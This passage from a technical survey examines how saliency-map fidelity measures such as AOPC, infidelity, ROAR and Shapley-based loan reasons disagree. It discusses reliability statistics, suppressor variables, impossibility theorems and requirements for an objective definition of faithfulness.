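The choice between Shapley and occlusion values also matters when a bank selects the reasons it gives for refusing a loan, a problem Shanklin and colleagues discuss. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each has a single-factor effect of zero, as in map B. Shapley values can mislead when the penalty requires both factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the estimated risk by 4 points, but only together. Each gets a Shapley value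 of 2 and ranks below two independent factors worth 3 and 2.5, although correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points.

### Agreement across 10,000 images

These examples prove that measures can disagree, but not that they do on real networks. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with a convolutional network that classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. They made maps for all 10,000 test images with plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to relevance propagation. They also made maps with an edge detector, which ignores the network.

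They scored every map with the AOPC in both removal orders and with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's correlation between a map's values and the effects of removing single features. They computed each measure with two fills, the mean colour and random colours. They then used statistics from psychological testing to check how consistent the scores were.

One of these is Krippendorff's alpha, which shows whether a measure ranks the saliency methods in the same order on every image:

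α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often treat a value below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for the AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first and replaced by the mean colour, so the rankings disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. Without the edge detector, alpha fell to 0.37, and it fell to 0.13 when random colours also replaced the mean colour. Alpha for the single-feature correlation never exceeded 0.18.

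Choosing a method by its average score can be misleading. With 10,000 images, Tomsett and colleagues could estimate the average AOPC very precisely, but the method with the best average often won't have the best map for the next image. A doctor looking at one scan needs to know how faithful the map for that scan is.

However, a low alpha doesn't prove that a measure is faulty. Tomsett and colleagues rely on the principle that a valid measure must be reliable. This holds for repeated measurements of the same thing, but it need not hold across different images. One method may be more accurate for images with redundant evidence and another for images without it, and an accurate measure would then rank them differently from image to image.

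The average rank correlation between saliency methods measures whether they get high scores on the same images. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.67 and was highest for the AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first. Tomsett and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of reliability. But it may also mean that the score depends more on the image than on the map, because an image with a low starting score limits the AOPC of every map.

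For the last comparison, the table shows the rank correlation between two measures over all the images, for each saliency method. In "AOPC, most", the most relevant pixels are removed first, and in "AOPC, least", the least relevant are. Removed pixels are replaced with the mean colour unless stated otherwise.

| Measures compared | Gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
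|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature correlation and AOPC, most | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-feature correlation and AOPC, least | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most and AOPC, least | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC, most: random colours and mean colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Even the last row, where only the fill differs, has correlations as low as 0.57. The single-feature correlation is almost unrelated to the AOPC in either order.

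If the correlations in the third row use the raw AOPC values, as they appear to, a positive number means disagreement, because a low AOPC is good when the least relevant pixels are perturbed first. The 0.77 for SHAP then means that its maps tended to do badly in one order on the same images where they did well in the other. A likely reason is that the network's score drops easily for some images, whichever pixels are perturbed first.

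### An edge detector gets the best score

The two removal orders also reversed the overall ranking of the methods. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked best if the mean colour replaced them, and SHAP ranked best if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked best, and gradient times input ranked last.

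An edge detector can't explain a network it never uses, so its high score is a fault in the test. Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes: edge-like maps give low values to large areas of one colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. The score therefore stays high for reasons unrelated to the map's accuracy.

The other cause affects gradient times input and SHAP, which also produce negative values. For these maps, the test first removes the pixels marked as evidence *against* the class. Removing them should raise the score if the map is right, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the score on those could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 80%, these maps did better than a random order, so part of the ranking depended on how confident the network was.

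Tomsett and colleagues stress that they used one model and one task. Their results show that fidelity measures can be unreliable, but not how often. They advise users to repeat the checks on their own model and data. They also removed single pixels from very small images, and replacing a single pixel with the mean colour hides it poorly when its neighbours remain. Still, Blücher and colleagues found similar reversals with a larger network and much larger regions, so the problem isn't confined to this set-up.

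### Reliability is not validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Tomsett and colleagues could test only reliability, because testing validity requires knowing the true maps. A reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, the file sizes in Samek and colleagues' study gave consistent rankings without measuring anything about the network.

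*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a way to get closer to validity. It defines a measure's "diagnosticity" as

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v),

the probability that measure F prefers explanation u to explanation v, given that u really is more faithful. Without ground truth, the difficulty is to find such pairs. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), the study compared explanations from real methods with random ones and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures common for text models, were the most diagnostic.

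Ranking a real method's map above a random one is a weak test of a fidelity measure. Guided backpropagation maps aren't random, but they hardly change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. A measure could have perfect diagnosticity, always ranking real methods above random maps, and still rank guided backpropagation above more accurate methods.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, set a harder test, with several degrees of error. They trained a logistic regression model on artificial data. The model adds up its features xᵢ, each multiplied by a weight cᵢ, and converts the sum into a probability. They took the products xᵢcᵢ as the true explanations, then made them steadily worse by giving a growing share of them to the wrong inputs. They tested three measures:

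- The prediction gap adds noise to the k top-ranked features and records how far the model's output moves.
- Ablation alters features in order of importance and tracks how much worse the model performs over the whole dataset.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of other sets. The set closest to the others on average gets the best score.

Only ablation ranked all the versions correctly. Bottleneck distance didn't distinguish the correct explanations from those with half the rows shuffled, and the prediction gap rose and fell without a clear pattern.

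The prediction gap may have performed poorly because it favours features with large weights cᵢ, while the explanations rank features by xᵢcᵢ. Adding noise of a fixed size to xᵢ changes the weighted sum in proportion to cᵢ, whatever the value of xᵢ. Gradient maps and relevance maps differ in the same way.

### How much do the measures disagree on ordinary data?

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) warns that explanation methods often leave practitioners with conflicting answers and no reliable measure for choosing between them. In response, Barr and colleagues tested whether the measures themselves agree. To their artificial dataset they added four public ones, which are tables of numbers and categories, not images, and include spam emails and credit applications. They ranked random explanations together with explanations from three methods, each with four different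 reference inputs.

They found "little consensus" and called the result a wake-up call for the field, but their own list of the three best explanations for each dataset shows more agreement. The prediction gap and ablation gave the same top three in the same order on all five datasets, and only bottleneck distance differed. The prediction gap and ablation also disagreed further down the rankings.

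Bottleneck distance is also the least convincing of the three as a measure of fidelity. It favors explanations that resemble the other candidates, and Barr and colleagues acknowledge that if most candidates are poor, it will probably select a poor one. Its disagreement with the other two measures is therefore weak evidence against them.

Changing the settings of a single measure can also change the ranking. On the spam data, which has 57 features, Barr and colleagues used the prediction gap to compare integrated gradients with different reference inputs. Examples of the opposite class were the best reference for k up to 11, a sample of the training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger k. They note that there is no theoretical basis for choosing k. With one kind of noise, random explanations ranked above those that used the median.

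### Training an explainer on ten measures

If no single measure is trustworthy, an evaluator might combine several. *DeepFaith* goes further and trains a neural network, the explainer, to produce maps that score well on ten measures together. The procedure for images has four steps:

1. Make maps of each image with 14 existing saliency methods, and drop near-duplicates.
2. Score the remaining maps on all ten measures, and discard any map that falls into the bottom 13% or so on even one of them.
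3. Train the explainer to imitate the maps that are left.
4. Gradually shift the training towards another goal, a high correlation between the map's total for a set of features and the change in the score when that set is removed.

The trained explainer makes each map from the image alone, without running the network. For one network that classifies retinal scans, it took 0.6 milliseconds per map, compared with 78 for integrated gradients. But its maps stay the same if someone changes the network's weights, so it would fail the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues unless someone retrained it after each change.

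*DeepFaith* supports this approach with a theorem that a map would be optimal on all ten measures if it achieved the best possible correlation for every collection of feature sets. The proof derives a simpler requirement from this condition, which is that removing a set of features must lower the score at least as much as removing any set with a lower total on the map.

No map of the three-feature model meets this requirement. Removing x₃ lowers the score by 0.4 and removing x₂ doesn't lower it, so x₃ needs a higher value than x₂. But removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the score by 1, while removing x₁ and x₃ lowers it by only 0.4, so x₂ needs a higher value than x₃.

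The max in the example shows that an optimal map can't exist for every model, and redundant evidence of this kind is common in photographs. The 2025 paper and its conference version, *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), both present the map's existence as established, but the proposition on which the theorem rests assumes that it exists.

The theorem also covers a modified form of infidelity, in which *DeepFaith* replaces the squared error with a correlation. Doubling every effect that a map predicts therefore doesn't change its score. This makes the measures easier to optimise together, but it ignores the size of the predicted effects, which infidelity was meant to check.

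### What an average rank hides

*Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* reports that the explainer consistently outperforms all earlier methods on all the measures. The detailed results in the 2025 paper are weaker. When the methods explained a vision transformer on the retina scans, the explainer had the best average rank of the 15 methods but came first on only one of the ten measures. The table gives the ranks of four methods on four of the measures, where 1 is best. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. Monotonicity correlation relates a map's values to how much the score varies when features are altered.

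| Method | Correlation, random sets | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's correlation | Monotonicity correlation | AOPC | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Score-CAM | 1 | 4 | 15 | 6 (tied) | 7.0 |
| Relevance propagation | 14 | 15 | 1 | 13 | 12.0 |

Score-CAM and relevance propagation each came first on one measure and last on another. Averaging these conflicting ranks gives a single order, but that order depends on several choices.

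A method's average rank depends partly on which other methods are included. KernelSHAP beat the explainer on six of the ten measures but has a worse average rank, because several methods ranked between the two on the other four and put KernelSHAP further behind. Leaving out some of those methods would narrow the gap or even reverse the order, without changing either map.

The overall ranking also depends on which measures we count. The AOPC and two of the other measures ranked all 15 methods in the same order, because they summarise the same removal curve. For example, the AOPC averages how much of the score is gone and the deletion score averages how much is left, so for each method the two add up to about 1. If these three measures count as one, KernelSHAP falls from a clear second place to a tie with Grad-CAM++. Similarly, in the three-feature example, map A wins by three measures to two,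 but one of its three, the gap between the curves, is just the difference between the two AOPC values. Without that measure, the maps tie.

The explainer also had an advantage over the other methods, because it was trained on maps selected with the ten measures, and its second training goal closely matches some of those measures. Its good average shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence of fidelity. Better evidence would come from a measure that played no part in the training, or from a model with a known answer.

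Using several measures is still useful if the evaluator reports them separately, as Tomsett and colleagues recommend for testing new saliency methods. On the retina scans, the explainer beat plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LIME on all ten measures, so it ranks above those four however the measures are weighted. Each of the other ten methods beat the explainer on at least one measure, so ranking them against it requires deciding which measures matter most.

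Agreement among all the measures can't correct for a choice they share. In the three-feature example, no measure in the table can separate the two maps when the replacement value is 1. If a fill disturbs a network in the same way in ten removal tests, all ten may rank the same wrong map first.

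## What an objective definition would require

An objective definition of fidelity has to specify in advance what makes a saliency map correct, because agreement among fidelity measures can't establish that any of them is right. Researchers disagree about how far that is possible. Some want to state an exact problem first and derive the measure from it. Others think the word "fidelity" leaves several choices open, and these depend on what the map will be used for.

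### Three assumptions behind the existing tests

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from the evaluation, both people's ratings of a map and comparisons with regions people have marked as relevant. This exclusion matters most when the model is wrong. A network that calls a bus a locomotive had some basis for its answer, but no annotator can mark the "correct" evidence for that answer.

They found that the tests researchers use rest on three assumptions:

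- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

Simple models violate all three assumptions. For an image with two pixels, a and b, the models a² + b and a + b give the same score whenever each pixel is 0 or 1. But when both pixels are 1, the gradient maps are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Under the model assumption, this difference means that gradient maps are unfaithful, even though both maps give the correct derivatives.

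The prediction assumption fails for max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two features. If the features change from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1), the score stays at 1, but the gradient moves entirely from x₁ to x₂. A measure that rewards stable maps would penalise an accurate gradient map for this change. The linearity assumption underlies the removal tests and fails whenever evidence occurs twice, as with the locomotive's two headlamps. Jacovi and Goldberg say they don't necessarily endorse this assumption.

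Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample, and every method ends up "unfaithful". Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs, and when it is faithful enough to be useful.

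This argument works against maps that are supposed to represent the whole reasoning process, but not against narrow claims. An occlusion map, for example, shows exactly how far the score falls when a grey square covers each patch. A graded notion also needs a threshold for "faithful enough", and a doctor may reasonably want a higher one than a developer looking for bugs. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal definition to others.

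### What people take a map to mean

In a second 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They studied text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor chooses the class from those words alone. Researchers accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input.

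But the selector can pass on the answer in a way no reader would guess, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words, not the words themselves. On one set of news articles, this network was right 41% of the time for one such classifier, compared with 25% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the classifier's own predictor used the positions, but the accepted definition of faithfulness doesn't rule it out.

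Jacovi and Goldberg require an explanation to be "aligned" as well as faithful. It is faithful if it accurately describes causes in the model's decision process, and aligned if those causes work in the way people assume when they see the explanation. Someone who sees highlighted words may assume that the words support the decision, that they are enough for it, or that they include everything that influenced it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a system in which the model first decides from the full text, and a selector then looks for words that lead to the same decision on their own. Readers can assume that these words are enough for the decision, but not that the model ignored the rest.

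Saliency maps have the same ambiguity. A bright patch over the rails can mean that the network would fail without them, or that it could recognise the locomotive from the rails alone. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) argues more generally that evidence about a model has no meaning until someone interprets it, so alignment is a property of the interpretation, not of the evidence.

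How people read the map determines which claim to test, but whether that claim is true depends on the model's behaviour. This use of human judgement differs from the one Jacovi and Goldberg excluded. A harder problem is that two people may read the same map differently. Stating the intended claim in writing would help, although some readers will ignore it.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024; published in a journal in 2026) that researchers work in the wrong order, designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards, so "the method defines the problem it solves".

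Their main evidence comes from suppressor variables. A suppressor carries no information about the answer by itself, but it improves the prediction because it is related to an informative feature. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can use age as a suppressor to correct the blood pressure reading.

In their simplest example, a model has to predict Y from two features: X₂, which is independent of Y, and X₁, which equals Y − X₂. The best model adds them, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2 and the model correctly outputs 1. A removal test that sets X₂ to 0 and leaves X₁ alone changes the output to −2, a fall of 3, so X₂ looks very important. But if X₂ had really been 0, X₁ would have been 1 and the output would still have been 1.

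In their other example, Y is 1 or −1, X₁ is Y plus noise, and X₂ is only noise, correlated with the noise in X₁. The best linear model uses X₂ to cancel some of the noise in X₁. With their illustrative noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂. A map of the weights would therefore give slightly more importance to the uninformative feature, X₂, than to the informative one, X₁.

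Haufe and colleagues want methods to give a feature importance only if it is statistically associated with the target, which is what the model is trained to predict. They call this the statistical association property. Gradient maps, relevance propagation, LIME and integrated gradients all lack it, as do Shapley values, at least under some definitions of what it means for a feature to be absent. Removal tests don't reveal the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse even though the suppressor isn't statistically associated with the target.

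Lighting, weather or an object that partly hides the subject could act as a suppressor in photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods gave importance to suppressors in artificial data, but states that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

The maps in these examples can still be right about the model. The model computes X₁ + X₂, so a map that gives both features the same weight describes its formula accurately. The map misleads only someone who takes it to mean that X₂ carries information about Y. Haufe and colleagues object that fidelity to the model isn't enough for most of the purposes people have in mind, and they are right. For example, the same map can't serve both a developer and a regulator. A developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know that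 the model uses X₂. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex needs to know whether the model exploits this information or only corrects other features for it.

They propose a different order of work:

1. Find out what information users and other affected people need.
2. Turn these needs into formally defined problems and requirements.
3. Design methods that solve the problems.
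4. Analyse in theory whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Translating needs into formal problems is the hardest step to make objective. Haufe and colleagues admit that no one can readily prove that a formal definition matches what people wanted, and they suggest having experts from several fields agree on the definition. But formal problems are useful in practice because researchers can use them to show that the information people want isn't available. For example, someone refused a loan may ask for the smallest change in their circumstances that would reverse the decision. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that finding this change generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal relations among those circumstances, which observational data alone can't provide.

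### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Haufe and colleagues expect to end up with several definitions of correctness, one for each kind of problem. Shanklin and colleagues explain how such definitions differ. They think that "faithfulness" names a single relation between an explanation and a model, but an incompletely specified one. To turn it into a measure, an evaluator has to fix three components:

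Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν.

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score. The distribution ν determines the comparisons ω, each pairing the input with an altered version. The assessment ℓ turns the two scores into a number that is high if the result favours the explanation. The aggregation A combines these numbers into one.

To compute the AOPC, the evaluator replaces the top 0, 1, 2 and more squares of an image and compares each result with the original. The evaluator assesses each comparison by the fall in the score and aggregates the falls by averaging them.

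Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form and sort them into three groups:

| Group | What has to be true of the explanation | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its values predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity; correlation over random sets |
| Dependence | Disturbing the marked features moves the score | AOPC; comprehensiveness; prediction gap for important features |
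| Retained support and invariance | The marked features keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency; insertion; prediction gap for unimportant features |

Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the order the map ranks them. The same map can pass a test of retained support and fail a test of dependence. Suppose either headlamp is enough for the network to recognise a locomotive. A map that marks only the left one passes the first test because that headlamp is sufficient, but fails the second because the network can still recognise the locomotive from the right one when the left is removed.

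Which errors matter most also depends on how the explanation is used. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies protein interactions. A list that tells the applicant what to change should include only items that have an effect. The scientist would rather check some false leads than miss a real interaction.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures disagree because they test different claims about the model. They reject the explanation that researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, since all the measures check a claim about the model against the model's scores. They also reject the idea that the measures estimate the same quantity with different errors, since each computes exactly the quantity it defines. They argue that the claims could be expected to differ because a list of importance values doesn't determine what the values mean.

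The second argument is convincing, but the first partly follows from their choice of measures. Their formula admits only measures that compare the scores of a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the network. It also excludes any test that requires an explanation to match the network's internal computation, a rival concept of fidelity that they mention. Their conclusion therefore holds for tests based on scores, but researchers may still disagree about the concept of fidelity itself.

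### The reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to a case where the law narrows the choices. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, splits the difference in estimated risk among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

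In this setting, there are good reasons for choosing one reference over another. A notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and one method in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A reference near the threshold also shows applicants where they fell short. The bank's method allows such a reference, although its inventors illustrate it with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

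The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. For example, the short credit history and high credit use add 4 points of risk only in combination. Shapley values assign 2 points to each, so a notice that gives two reasons omits both and lists two independent factors instead. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues don't recommend ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, because that method overlooks redundant factors. Splitting the effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but naming the factor serves the aim of helping applicants correct their records. The rules require accurate reasons but don't determine which of these considerations should take priority. Credit notices are a favourable case because they have written rules and a known purpose, whereas someone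 explaining a network's output for an ordinary photograph has much less basis for choosing a definition.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties, so that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable. The original result is narrower. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from a map how the model would respond to a change in one feature. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

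- Completeness: the map's values add up to the score minus the average score for the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases near its present value. Let specificity be the user's chance of being right in the worst case when the score rises, and sensitivity the same chance when it falls. The theorem states that

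specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so in the worst case the map is no better than guessing.

For example, suppose a model has one feature, and its score is 0 at the reference input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 1. Completeness requires the map's value to be 1. The map is therefore the same whether the score rises steadily between the two inputs or peaks at 1.2 when the feature is 0.8 and then falls to 1.

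The theorem also requires that the feature vary continuously around its current value and that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range the user asks about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, for which most methods give the right answer.

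*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts the earlier theorem, whose functions it describes as complex, with its own impossibility result, which needs only simple functions with one group of correlated features. That seems to overstate the difference, since the earlier proof needs only two linear pieces outside the range in question. More usefully, *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for maps that assign importance to groups of features instead of single features.

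A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but that test was very demanding because it required inferring the effect of changing one pixel by up to 10% of its range.

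A map from integrated gradients can be exactly right about the average gradient along its path and still not answer the user's question, so the theorem doesn't show that these maps are unfaithful. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradient maps, which aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient map always shows whether the score is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

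They also prove that users can answer such questions without a map, by running the model repeatedly. Suppose the score can't change faster than a known rate L, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a distance δ of the present value. With n random trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 30 trials give a chance of about 96%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time. The method is too slow for whole photographs, but it shows that a precise enough question has an objective answer. They conclude that researchers should define the task first, as Haufe and colleagues also recommend.

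### Reporting the choices

In 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for papers that use additive attributions, meaning maps that divide a prediction among the features. It is meant to make researchers state the choices that determine what a map's values mean. Their survey distinguishes five:

| Choice | Question it answers | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
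| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | Which quantity passes backwards through the layers? | Relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

The choice of value function would matter in Haufe and colleagues' example, where X₁ = Y − X₂. Setting X₂ to a fixed value while keeping X₁ unchanged produces a combination that may never occur in the data. Averaging over the values of X₂ that do occur with this X₁ avoids the problem but can give different Shapley values. "The Shapley value" of a feature is therefore ambiguous unless the paper reporting it specifies the value function.

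When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking first whether both explain the same score for the same features, then whether they use the same value function and reference, and finally how much of the difference comes from approximation error. Only a disagreement that these checks don't explain counts as real. Following this advice would prevent many pointless comparisons between gradient maps and Shapley values.

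They go further and say that dependence on the reference is a fault only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present their result as the only correct one. That seems too lenient. If a paper uses integrated gradients to explain a photograph of a black locomotive and states that the reference is a black image, the locomotive's black pixels will still get values of zero, because they don't differ from the reference. The paper has met the reporting requirement, but the map can't show whether the network relies on the locomotive.

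### Seven requirements

These positions and the faults in the earlier tests suggest seven requirements for an objective definition of fidelity. The table applies them to six tests: Samek and colleagues' AOPC, Selvaraju and colleagues' correlation with occlusion maps, Schulz and colleagues' guarantee for regions with zero bits, Yeh and colleagues' infidelity, Hooker and colleagues' ROAR, and Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks. In the row on tuning, "yes" means the researchers report no tuning on the test.

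| Requirement | AOPC | Occlusion correlation | Zero bits | Infidelity | ROAR | Hand-built networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated claim that could be false | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Justified comparisons and replacement values | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A rule for interactions | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| No appeal to plausibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
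| No tuning on the test itself | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reproducible results | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validation on known answers | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Infidelity has the clearest claim among the tests for ordinary networks, because the map has to predict a number and the prediction can be wrong. The zero-bit guarantee is equally definite but covers only regions that score exactly zero. AOPC gets "partly" because some maps were never meant to rank regions by the effect of removing them, and for those the evaluator has to supply the claim. ROAR gets "partly" because it tests the claim on a different network.

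No test fully justifies its comparisons. Samek and colleagues gave reasons for their random colours and square size, but other choices would have been just as reasonable. Others can't repeat Selvaraju and colleagues' correlation test exactly without the patch size. Even the hand-built networks depend on the decision to represent an absent feature by zero.

A rule for interactions has to specify which features get the credit when several act together. Lee and colleagues set an order of removal for each of their networks. In the infidelity measure, the perturbations determine the rule, but researchers rarely choose perturbations for the rule they produce.

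The requirement about tuning applies to the use of a measure as much as to its definition. Schulz et al. and Yeh et al. tuned their own maps on their tests, but another evaluator could avoid this problem by applying the same measures to maps that weren't tuned on them.

Most of the tests have mixed validation results. ROAR, for example, passed one check with a known answer and badly failed another. The hand-built networks meet this requirement by construction, but they are much simpler than the networks people want to explain.

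### Human opinion and other choices

All six tests meet the requirement to avoid plausibility, because none of their calculations uses a human-drawn outline of the object or anyone's opinion of a map. The pointing game and the tests with human-drawn boxes would fail it. Samek and colleagues had met this requirement by 2015.

Researchers disagree about whether a definition can be free of all choices. Haufe and colleagues expect formal problems to lead to objective measures, while Sarpong and Commey deny that any attribution method can do without assumptions. These views are compatible if the formal problem includes the assumptions. The two sides would then disagree about whether an evaluator can always justify choosing one problem over another. In the loan example, Shanklin and colleagues could justify the choice of reference but not the treatment of interactions.

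An evaluator can eliminate the remaining choices by making the claim as narrow as an occlusion map's, which concerns only the effect of hiding parts of an image behind squares of one size and colour. But a doctor wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on the lesion, not what happens when a grey square covers it. Someone has to decide which change to the scan, such as blurring the lesion or replacing it with healthy-looking tissue, would answer that question. A radiologist can give medical reasons for preferring healthy tissue, and other experts can examine those reasons before anyone has seen a saliency map.
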